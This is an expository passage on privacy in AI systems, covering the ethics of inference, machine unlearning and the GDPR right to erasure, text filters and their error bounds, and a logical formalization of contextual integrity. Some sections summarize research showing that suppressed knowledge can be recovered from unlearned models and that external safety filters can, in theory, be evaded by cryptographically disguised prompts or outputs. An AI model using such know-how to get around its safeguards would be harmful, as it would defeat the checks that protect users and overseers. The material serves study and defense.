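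Nissenbaum doesn't adopt the rule that an inferred fact deserves only the care due to the data behind it. Nor does she adopt the reverse, which common sense suggests, that shopping records deserve the care due to a pregnancy if they can reveal one. A logical or statistical link between two facts shows that a company can derive one from the other, but doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to. The inferred fact is its own type of information, so somebody has to ask again who will receive it and on what terms. For example, people can appropriately share their weight and exercise habits with a fitness app, but they expect medical confidentiality for heart disease. That expectation doesn't automatically disappear when the app's owner learns to predict the disease from their habits.

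Governments sometimes tighten the rules on a raw material because of what people can make from it. Nissenbaum cites ammonium nitrate fertilizer, which terrorists have used in bombs. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount to register. The example shows that permission to hold the ingredients does not include permission to make and use the product. The analogy has limits, because a bomb is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while a midwife has good reason to infer a pregnancy.

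Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, has difficulty with what she calls data primitives, such as a mouse click or a bare GPS coordinate, which sit at the bottom of the data chain. Privacy norms concern things people understand, like a diagnosis or an address. No norm applies to a click until somebody interprets it as, say, a search for syphilis. The theory therefore gives little guidance on collecting clicks, although everything further up the chain depends on them. Nissenbaum and several computer scientists, including Datta, had begun work on adding the origin of data to the theory, for cases where information type no longer gives enough protection. The same difficulty affects any specification that sorts data by type. For example, a question about Linux would not be labeled "gender", but Llama 3.3 used such questions to guess gender.

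### Whether inference from public facts wrongs anyone

Defenders of the data industry reply that people wrong nobody by drawing conclusions from facts they may lawfully know. They appeal to free speech and the right to think. Their reply is convincing against a rule that forbids all inference. People constantly draw conclusions about one another, doctors could not work without doing so, and the scientists who discovered that smoking causes cancer did not wrong Mary.

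It is less convincing about what people do with the conclusions. Every Hacker News comment in the re-identification experiment was public, but an employer who has matched the comments to a name is in a different position from readers who know only a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues observe that their models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. Pseudonymous users had relied on the investigator needing hours of work, a protection that no norm or guarantee had promised them. Nissenbaum similarly distinguishes ten strangers who each glimpse a shopper's cart on a different day from one company that records it every time.

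People's objections to an inference can depend on who uses it, not just on what is inferred. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own chats, and collected ratings of 215 inferences. The participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, though 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Their comfort depended heavily on the recipient, averaging 3.75 for use by the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the information. The sample is small and familiar with AI, and the chats were private, so the study can't show how many people object to inference from public posts. But the participants rated the same inferences for all three recipients, so the content of the inferences can't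 explain the drop.

The reply also depends on the inference being correct. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferred profiles to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. If a model wrongly infers that a woman is a man, she could miss such an offer even though nobody has learned anything true about her. A privacy test that scores only the attacker's accuracy would count her as protected.

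## Machine unlearning: removing data and suppressing content

Machine unlearning covers methods that remove the effect of chosen training data from a model and methods that stop a model from producing chosen content. Researchers and policymakers have promoted it since around 2016 as a way to honor the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) found 810 papers on the subject by December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

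A company can delete Alice's texts from a database without changing anything else, but a model trained on those texts has no separate entry for them. Each text slightly changed many parameters during training, and every later adjustment built on those changes.

### Exact unlearning

The most direct solution is to delete the texts and train a new model from scratch. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares distributions of models. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset that includes Alice's texts and then unlearns them. The unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without her texts would. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because it limits each record's effect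 without eliminating it. Eliminating it would require ε = 0, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from any record.

Bourtoule and colleagues also offer a cheaper method than full retraining:

1. Divide the dataset into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before adding each slice.
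4. To answer a query, let the models vote or average their predictions.
5. When somebody asks for deletion, go back to the copy saved before the record's slice and retrain that one model from there, without the record.

Suppose a million records are split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, so that each shard holds 50,000 records and each slice holds 1,000. If one of Alice's texts is in the thirtieth slice of its shard, the developer can keep the other 19 models and reuse the affected model's training on its first 29 slices.

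The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because eight random requests will fall in about seven of the 20 shards, and 39 requests in about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues tested these settings on a dataset of purchases, where handling eight requests was 4.6 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that drop to about two points, but the guarantee doesn't cover those other images.

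The method is rarely practical for large language models. Bogen and colleagues point out that it is very expensive at that scale and that a developer has to adopt it before training starts.

Alice also has to trust the developer. Bourtoule and colleagues' guarantee holds if the developer implements the procedure correctly, which she can't confirm by examining the finished model. Even a complete training log may not help. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, two datasets with no record in common can produce the same sequence of parameter updates. A developer could therefore show Alice a log that omits her texts even though the model was trained on them.

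### Certified removal

Approximate methods alter the trained model instead of rebuilding it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set a standard for such methods that takes its form from differential privacy. Let A be the training method, D the dataset, x the record to remove and M the removal method. M performs ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every record x in it and every set T of possible models,

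e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the probability that training on all the data and then removing x gives a model in T, and the denominator is the probability that training without x does. Unlearning is exact when ε = 0. A looser version of the definition adds an allowance δ for exceptions.

An altered model can have nearly the same parameters as a retrained one and still reveal that a removed record was in its training data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model that gives a feature a nonzero weight only if one particular record was in the training data. A removal method might shrink that weight almost to zero, but anyone who sees that it isn't exactly zero knows that the record was used.

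Their own method is for linear models, which base a prediction on a weighted sum of features. It also assumes a smooth, convex loss function, so that training has a single best solution. The method uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where that solution would lie without x, then moves the parameters there in one calculation, called a Newton step. The step is exact for least-squares regression, but for logistic regression it leaves a small error that could reveal something about x. The developer hides this error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The errors add up over repeated removals, so the developer must add more noise at the start or eventually retrain.

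None of these assumptions holds for a whole language model, whose loss function has many local minima. Later work improves the method for models that do meet them. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step can need so much noise that it damages parts of the model that should stay intact, while two steps need much less. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) reduces the noise in a different way.

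Alkhatib and colleagues object that having parameters close to a retrained model's is weak evidence of how a model behaves. They changed the weights of five image classifiers by at most 2%, and accuracy fell by 12% to 82%. This is a good argument against methods that aim only for similar parameters, but it doesn't affect Guo and colleagues' definition, which bounds the probability of every set of models and therefore, by post-processing, of every output.

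An odder consequence of that definition is that a model trained with differential privacy satisfies it without any removal, because the record had so little effect on the model. Google could answer a request to remove one sequence from VaultGemma by doing nothing, and the result would count as certified removal with ε = 2. Guo and colleagues accept this, since there is no need to remove data that a model never memorized. Bourtoule and colleagues don't, because to them forgetting means that the record has no influence at all. They disagree about what the developer owes the person who asked, which can't be settled mathematically.

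### Suppression is not removal

Most unlearning methods for language models and image generators provide neither guarantee. They make chosen content less likely to appear, either by training the model further to avoid it or by filtering the outputs of an unchanged model. Bogen and colleagues think such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the available methods do.

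Output suppression can't replace removal. If a law requires a company to remove a document's influence from a model, the company doesn't comply by only stopping the model from quoting the document, and the content may reappear.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this concern. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most methods that rely on further training as suppression and calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge. Experiments in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered unlearned knowledge by adjusting the model's internal activity, which suggests the knowledge was still there. The researchers tuned the adjustment on the same questions the model was supposed to have forgotten, so their result estimates the most anyone could recover. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning mainly suppressed the usual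 wording of an answer and left the fact largely intact.

Recovery isn't always complete, however. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), further teaching restored only part of what the models had lost, and the shortfall was larger when they had unlearned more. A case study in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that further training undid the forgetting produced by several methods but not by the paper's own. It is too early to conclude that every method merely hides knowledge. But a model's failure to produce information is weak evidence that the information has been removed, and the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that stronger suppression need not mean better removal. Removal is harder still for AI agents because they keep memories outside the model, and according to the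 survey nobody has yet solved removal across several independent agents.

Developers can also plan for deletion before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that have a component for a particular source, and the developer can switch that component off. With the Harry Potter component on, a model continued the first book's opening words with a passage that mentioned Hogwarts. With it off, the continuation was about a city council. This approach is promising for a book, which has a title and a known text, but less so for a fact like Alice's divorce, which has neither.

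### What remains after removal

Another of the five mismatches is that removing data doesn't reliably suppress content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model can still produce if it has learned from many other numbers what phone numbers look like.

It isn't clear which training data to delete to remove a concept such as "Spiderman". Removing every copyrighted picture the developer can find would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about spiders, comic books, the colors red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for other purposes. Retraining from scratch is supposed to be the standard for judging other unlearning methods, but someone must first decide which data to leave out.

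*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that the developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licenses. Human judges rated its largest version about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on far more data. The dataset contained no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, so Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as a model that has perfectly unlearned them. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", it still drew a recognizable version of the character. The dataset included personal photographs that their owners had licensed for reuse, some apparently taken at Disney World. Alkhatib and colleagues got similar results with SpongeBob SquarePants. Deleting the studios' own images could not have prevented these results, because the dataset contained none.

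If the developer retrains without Alice's texts, the unlearning is exact by Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, but the new model can still learn her secret, the divorce, from Bob's messages, just as a model could still learn about Mickey Mouse from the holiday photographs. Deleting Bob's messages as well would protect Alice better, but he may want to keep them. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with photographs, asking whether a request should cover only portraits of the person or also family pictures and pictures with the person in the background.

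A third mismatch arises because a model's output depends on the prompt as well as on its training. Suppose a developer removes all of one person's data, but the model has learned from the records of many similar people. If a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model can still infer a private fact about their health, even though the removal worked as defined.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect, in which a prompt reintroduces knowledge that the model has unlearned or never had. In the paper's example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger but keeps cats, stripes and large size, which the model needs to describe other animals such as zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Even exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because a model that never encountered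 tigers could follow the same description. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to controlling dangerous content and explicitly exclude privacy, but the health example works in much the same way.

The fourth mismatch is between a model's outputs and what people do with them. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one more chemical detail, which is harmless by itself. Likewise, somebody could forward a sentence from the lawyer's form to Alice's employer. Unlearning acts on the model, so it can't control how people use the outputs.

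Finally, unlearning can have unintended effects. Removing some facts may change a model's answers about others, and suppressing Mickey Mouse may also suppress parodies and other cartoon mice.

To address many of these problems, Alkhatib and colleagues propose certifying a model's outputs directly instead of comparing it with a retrained model. A developer might guarantee, for example, that a system reveals a user's private information with a probability of at most 1%. This is closer to what most users care about, and anyone with suitable test data could check it. It requires a grading function, chosen in advance, that scores each output against a correct answer, which Alkhatib and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes the target harm explicit. But the function, as they define it, doesn't depend on who receives the output, so the score is the same whether the recipient is Alice's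 lawyer or her employer. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the test data, and prompts from someone deliberately looking for a secret may not. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and point to methods that could reduce it.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an organization to erase their personal data on several grounds, such as unlawful processing. If they object to the processing, the organization must also erase the data unless it has "compelling legitimate grounds" to continue. Even where a ground applies, the law makes exceptions for purposes such as complying with legal obligations, research and archiving in the public interest.

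A case about a church register shows how much judgment decisions about erasure take. *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Belgian man, baptized in 1955, who asked his diocese in 2021 to delete every reference to him. The diocese crossed out his entry but left it legible. In October 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that this was not erasure, but that the diocese could keep the data if it showed compelling grounds or met the conditions for archiving. She left that "complex case-by-case assessment" to the Belgian court.

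Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, and the case doesn't involve AI. Still, a model that retains Alice's data but has learned not to mention it somewhat resembles the crossed-out entry. By contrast, a 2019 ruling of the same court, which Bogen and colleagues discuss, allowed Google to meet a request by hiding links from people searching a person's name in the EU, without necessarily deleting the stored information. Suppression may therefore satisfy the law in some settings but not in others.

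Whether Article 17 applies to trained models is still disputed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, addressed part of the question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training set, or obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A proof of differential privacy or certified removal could support a developer's case, but a regulator would still have to decide what is insignificant and which attacks are reasonably likely.

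The opinion also covers developers who train on personal data without consent by relying on a "legitimate interest", which the regulator must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The regulator considers, among other things, what those people could reasonably expect. The EDPB lists factors such as their relationship with the company, the source of the data, its privacy settings and the context of collection. These factors overlap considerably with Nissenbaum's parameters, and the EDPB leaves the weighing to regulators in each case.

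The GDPR treats information about an identifiable person as that person's data, whoever wrote it. This is broader than a definition that covers only Alice's own texts, so Bob's message to Charlie about her is partly her data. A company that accepted her deletion request would still need to find the message and consider whether Bob or Charlie has an interest in keeping it.

The rules are also under review. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe, said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that it had been discussing agents and model training with several of them. The law professor Douwe Korff examines how a proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would change the rules for training on personal data in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten*, an essay published by the Swedish legal firm Lawgent in November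 2026.

### When the wrong lies in using the data

Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private facts about them over a model that never trained on the data but may reveal such facts. Defenders of removal can reply that which model is better depends on what the person is complaining about. If a company trained on Alice's texts without her permission, it wronged her even if the model never mentions her. Bogen and colleagues agree that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant in such a case, and that later inferences about her may be acceptable if they draw only on data the company was entitled to use. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves accept that guarantees about outputs may not satisfy a law that forbids using the data.

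Exact unlearning works best when the wrong lies in using the data for training. If a messaging service passes Alice's texts to a model developer, that transfer is itself an information flow, with a sender, a recipient and conditions that it may have broken. A formal definition can capture whether a model was trained on those texts, because that doesn't depend on who later reads its answers. A court or regulator still has to decide whether the use was wrong and which records are covered. Retraining without those records then removes their influence, and the developer no longer benefits from them through the model.

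The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered a developer who trains a model unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous. If operating the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the original breach should not affect whether the developer may use it. Regulators can still punish the breach, with fines for example, and Velli (2024) notes the EDPB's reminder that people can request erasure of unlawfully processed data. But a developer who meets the anonymity test could keep a model built partly from texts it had no right to use.

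## Filters on text

A developer who can't remove a secret from a model can still check the text that goes into and comes out of it. Sanitization finds sensitive strings and deletes or masks them before anyone uses the text to train or prompt a model. An output filter blocks or alters a model's answer before the user sees it. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, developers commonly use classifiers on users' prompts, models' answers and training data.

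All these filters use a rule f that takes a string x and returns either "allow" or "block". A filter that masks words applies such a rule to each part of the text. Filters leave the model unchanged, unlike output suppression, which modifies it.

### What each kind of filter can guarantee

The simplest filters match patterns. An engineer writes a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, and a program removes every string that fits. The engineer can prove that no such string survives, but the proof doesn't cover other ways of writing the same number. Brown and colleagues point out that a program easily finds a social security number in digits but has difficulty when somebody describes the digits in words. An engineer can add patterns only for the variations they think of.

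*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors of personal information on 1,000 artificial documents in 25 languages. F1 again counts both misses and false alarms. The last column covers the most sensitive items, such as health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth.

| Detector | Method | F1 | Sensitive items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a name recognizer | 0.20 | 7% |
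| GLiNER | Small trained model | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small trained model | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model | 0.64 | 77% |

Presidio, a Microsoft tool, found 23% of the items that appeared in full but only 2% of those that appeared in part, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. It also missed most of the masked items, which matters less because these included placeholders such as "[NAME]" that reveal little. Two people checked a sample of the benchmark's labels and disagreed substantially only on how sensitive an item is.

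Trained classifiers do better because they learn from examples and can use the surrounding words. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, labels names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that the filter found 98.08% of the sensitive items in a corrected version of a standard benchmark. At that rate, if misses were independent, a document with 24 such items, about the average in Vats and colleagues' collection, would have a 37% chance of keeping at least one.

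An error rate measured on one collection of text may not hold for another. Privacy Filter's F1 score was 0.97 on OpenAI's corrected benchmark and 0.51 on REDACT, though part of the gap is because REDACT covers 51 types of information and the filter covers eight. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) warns users not to treat the filter as "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee".

None of the eight categories covers a divorce. The filter might mask Alice's name, but an employer who receives the message from her account would still know it was about her. In OpenAI's example, Maya Chen emails Jordan to confirm the date of a product launch, and the filter masks both names, the date, a file number and her contact details. This version might suit a company that wants to store the email for analysis, but it would be useless to Jordan, who needs the date. *CAPID* (2026) similarly argues that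 tools for protecting users' questions to chatbots often remove personal details that a good answer depends on.

Classifiers for harmful content make the same kind of mistake. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a filter flagged a safe answer that challenged a harmful stereotype. Without any filter, only 37 of 2,853 answers in that study's test were harmful. With harm this rare, a filter that wrongly blocked even 2% of the harmless answers would stop 56 of them, more than the total number of harmful ones.

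Exact-match blocking compares a model's output with its training text. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that checks each token before a model adds it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence listed in an index of the training data, the model must choose another. The index sometimes gives a false match but never misses a sequence it contains, so no indexed sequence can appear in the output. Memorized content still got through in slightly altered form.

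The guarantee also misses some personal information. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues indexed only sequences that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. A message that Alice sent once would not be in the index. Indexing every sequence would take a feasible 40.5 gigabytes instead of 1.6, but it would block more harmless phrases. The filter also treats a leaked address the same way as an accurate quotation from a president's speech. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that a definition of memorization should include close paraphrases, but acknowledge that what counts as memorized differs between, for example, English prose and computer code.

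### A limit for any filter that receives only text

Suppose an AI assistant handles 100 requests in which it might send the sentence "Alice is getting a divorce". Sending it would be proper in 60 of them and improper in 40. A filter that receives only the sentence gets the same input every time, which leaves it three options:

1. Always allow the sentence, which lets through 40 improper disclosures.
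2. Always block it, which stops 60 proper ones.
3. Block it at random with probability b. The expected number of errors is then 40(1 − b) + 60b, or 40 + 20b, which is lowest when b = 0.

No such filter can average fewer than 40 errors. In general, if q is the share of requests in which a sentence is improper, the filter's error rate on that sentence is at least min(q, 1 − q). Let P(x) be the share of all requests that involve sentence x, and q(x) the value of q for that sentence. The error rate over all requests then satisfies

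error rate ≥ Σ P(x) × min(q(x), 1 − q(x))

where the sum runs over all sentences. The proof makes no assumption about how the filter works, so the limit is the same for a simple pattern, the most capable language model or a careful human reader. Brown and colleagues make the same point without the mathematics. The context that makes a text sensitive may not be in the text, and then even people can't judge it.

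The bound weights both kinds of error equally, which a designer may not want. If an improper disclosure is five times as bad as a wrongly blocked message, allowing the sentence causes 40 errors with a total weight of 200, while blocking it causes 60 errors with a total weight of 60. The filter should then block it, even though this causes more errors. Someone has to choose the factor of five, because the sentence itself doesn't determine it.

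How much this limit matters depends on how often q is near one half. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication. It labels sensitive items in 200 documents as either "mandatory", meaning unsafe to share anywhere, or "contextual", meaning that whether they are safe to share depends on the situation. In the study, 85 people redacted passages from some of the documents. They masked 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones, and left 94.1% of the ordinary text alone. Some participants masked all the contextual items and others hardly any. Two people who saw the same contextual item disagreed on whether to mask it about a third of the time.

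These figures don't measure q directly. The benchmark presents documents without the surrounding situation, so participants may have imagined different recipients, or they may have had different standards. The figures do suggest that contested items are common in real documents, where the researchers labeled many more items contextual than mandatory.

The same researchers tested 35 models. The best group, large language models with editing tools, averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the documents that people had also redacted, these models scored slightly above the participants' pooled choices. But in most documents the scoring rule neither rewards nor penalizes the decision to mask a contextual item, as long as the mask covers it cleanly. This is a fair way to compare tools when nobody can say what the right answer is, but it means that a high score shows little about the cases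 where Alice would most need help.

### Adding context turns the filter into a judge

Now suppose the filter also receives the name of the recipient, and the 100 requests divide like this:

| Recipient | Proper | Improper | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's lawyer | 48 | 2 | Allow | 2 |
| Alice's employer | 12 | 38 | Block | 12 |

The minimum number of errors falls from 40 to 14. The 12 wrongly blocked messages might be ones in which Alice had asked the assistant to explain her absence. To allow them, the filter would also need her consent as an input, which is part of what Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

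Each addition can lower the bound, but the later ones are harder to obtain. A program can read an address from an email, but someone or something has to interpret the situation to establish whether the person at that address is acting as Alice's manager or as her friend, or whether "tell them whatever you need to" covers her divorce. The filter also needs access to Alice's messages and information about her relationships, which creates another flow of information about her.

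An engineer could write a table of rules for every combination of sender, recipient and conditions, and prove that the program follows it. The proof assumes that the program receives correct descriptions of all three. If a classifier or a language model supplies those descriptions, the proof covers only the final step of applying the rules, and the whole system is judging what is appropriate. The evidence for such judgments is past accuracy, as it is for the language models that researchers test as judges of information flows.

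A filter's correct decision about a text can also become wrong later. Brown and colleagues note that the Panama Papers findings were confidential during the investigation and public afterwards, while the sources' identities had to stay secret. Removing part of a text can also change the context of what remains.

### Limits from computing power

The 60-to-40 argument is about missing information. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter can also fail for lack of computing power, even if harm depends on the text alone. They study filters that are separate from a language model and lack full access to its internals. A useful filter must also accept innocent prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything.

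Their theorems about prompts show that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter within a stated limit can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Their theorem about outputs shows that for any model with sufficiently varied outputs, there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's.

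| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Accepts or rejects prompts when the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All efficient ones |
| Accepts or rejects prompts when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient ones |
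| Accepts or rejects outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter can't consult the standard of harm | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model |
| Rewrites or rejects prompts | A watermark exists that survives the permitted edits | All efficient ones limited to those edits |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on it. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. "Efficient" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

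Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make AI safe with external filters alone. This goes further than their theorems, which show only that such filters fail for some models. A developer needs a filter for one particular model, which may be nothing like the ones in the proofs. Ball and colleagues admit that their models may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, thieves used one such flaw to steal over $60 million from programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

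The output theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is trivial when anyone can easily tell whether an output is harmful. Their example of a harder case is an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients.

More computing power might help with such a plan, but it can't help a filter that receives only Alice's sentence. Ball and colleagues argue, however, that if a prompt filter were as capable as the model it guards, people could use the filter instead of the model, and they would still need a way to ensure that the filter's judgment was sound.

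### One framework for every prompt

A review by Ganesh and colleagues found that most methods for protecting prompts are meant for every use. They started with 228 papers from four surveys and kept the 31 about prompts. Of these, 18 don't discuss when their method might fail. The most common approach was differential privacy (12 papers), followed by sanitization and related ways of disguising text (eight).

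None of the 11 publicly available tools that Ganesh and colleagues found uses differential privacy. Five run a model on the user's own computer, four sanitize prompts and two rely on cryptography. The researchers take this as a sign that ease of use decides what people adopt. The sample is small and depends on what the surveys covered, but only a very unusual omission would reverse the pattern.

They argue that no single framework can combine strong guarantees, good answers, low cost, adaptability to different fields and ease of use. For example, three imaginary users need different things:

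- Avery wants a marathon training plan and worries about targeted advertising.
- Sasha summarizes confidential company documents.
- Tao, who is not a native English speaker, wants quick help with casual emails and would like to avoid sharing unnecessary identifying details.

Sanitization may be enough for Tao, but it could leave Avery open to targeted advertising and leak Sasha's company secrets, because an attacker can often use the remaining words to reconstruct what the tool removed. Differential privacy would make the answers too poor for Sasha and Tao, and cryptography would cost too much for Avery and Tao.

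The argument rests partly on the claim that adaptability conflicts with ease of use, because a tool that adapts to every field needs users who understand privacy well enough to guide it. This conflict looks less permanent than the argument implies, since a capable assistant could work out much of the context without asking the user. But the user would then be relying on the assistant's judgment, which has the problems described above.

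Their main recommendation, separate deployments for separate uses, fits the error bound well. They mention ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which keep health conversations apart from other uses. A medical detail is nearly always relevant in such a service, so q is close to 0. The same detail would nearly always be out of place in a tool for screening job applicants, so q would be close to 1. A simple filter could do well in either service but not in a general chatbot that handles both tasks.

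### The case for filters

Filters work well on strings that are improper in almost every context. If 99 of 100 card numbers in outgoing text are improper, a filter that blocks them all is wrong 1% of the time. Card numbers also have a fixed length and a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits. About nine in ten random numbers of the right length have the wrong check digit, so a filter that tests it raises fewer false alarms. Brown and colleagues, who reject any claim that sanitization preserves privacy, still recommend it for removing information that has a fixed form and is private in any context.

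Privacy Filter also needs little computing power. It processes a long document in a single pass and can run on a laptop, so the unfiltered text doesn't have to leave the user's machine. Developers can adapt it by training it further on a small amount of specialized data, which raised its F1 score from 54% to 96% in one of OpenAI's tests. If a company removes most of the passwords and account numbers from its training data, a model has fewer to memorize, even if no one can prove that none remain.

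Supporters of general-purpose filters add that a weak filter is better than none, and that users who have to choose a different tool for each task may not use any. Ganesh and colleagues accept that a basic filter can be valuable but warn that people who trust it too much may share things they would otherwise have kept private. Whether a filter helps therefore depends partly on how its makers describe it. OpenAI presents Privacy Filter as one layer of protection among several. For sensitive work such as medicine and law, where missed items and unnecessary deletions can both do damage, OpenAI recommends that people keep reviewing the results.

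## Contextual integrity written in logic

Nissenbaum's five parameters (sender, recipient, subject, type of information and condition) look like the columns of a rule table. She and three computer scientists wrote such rules as formulas in temporal logic, which engineers already used to specify how programs should behave. It has operators for "at some earlier time" and "at some later time". Their paper, *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), formalized "some aspects" of the theory and tried the result on three US laws: HIPAA, which covers health records, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers personal financial information, and COPPA, which covers children's data online.

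In the model, agents hold roles, such as doctor or bank, and send messages containing attributes of particular people, such as Alice's account balance. A trace records, step by step, who holds which role, who knows what and who sends what to whom. An agent who receives a message learns its contents and anything that follows from them under a list of computation rules. For instance, someone who learns a street, city and state also learns the postal code. The rules cover only inferences that somebody thought to list, which probably wouldn't include the link between a "hook turn" and Melbourne.

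Norms come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a message if certain conditions hold, and a negative norm forbids a message unless certain conditions hold. A message is lawful if at least one positive norm permits it and it respects every negative norm:

lawful = (φ⁺₁ ∨ … ∨ φ⁺ₙ) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ … ∧ φ⁻ₘ)

Here φ⁺ stands for a positive norm, φ⁻ for a negative one, ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". For example, HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, but another clause requires the patient's authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes. If a hospital sends those notes to an outside doctor for treatment without authorization, the message satisfies the positive norm but breaks the negative one, so it is unlawful unless an exception applies.

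### A bank's duty to give notice

Under one GLBA clause, a bank that shares a consumer's private financial information with an unaffiliated company must notify the consumer, either before or after sharing it. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, write this as a negative norm. In simplified form, it applies to every message in which b sends r information of type t about q:

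bank(b) ∧ ¬affiliate(r, b) ∧ consumer(q, b) ∧ private(t) → P notice(b, q, r, t) ∨ F notice(b, q, r, t)

The symbol ¬ means "not", the arrow means "only if", P means "at some earlier time" and F means "at some later time". In words, if b is a bank, r is not its affiliate, q is its consumer and t is private financial information, then b must at some time tell q about the disclosure to r. The formula includes all five of Nissenbaum's parameters, and the part after the arrow is the transmission principle.

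Suppose Alice's bank sends four messages in a week:

| Day | Message | Does the clause apply? | Status at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alice's balance to Acme, an unaffiliated company | Yes | Satisfied by Wednesday's notice |
| Tuesday | Alice's balance to the bank's own subsidiary | No, the recipient is an affiliate | Satisfied |
| Wednesday | Notice to Alice about the disclosure to Acme | No, it contains no private financial information | Satisfied |
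| Thursday | Alice's balance to Birch, another unaffiliated company | Yes | Open, since no notice has gone out |

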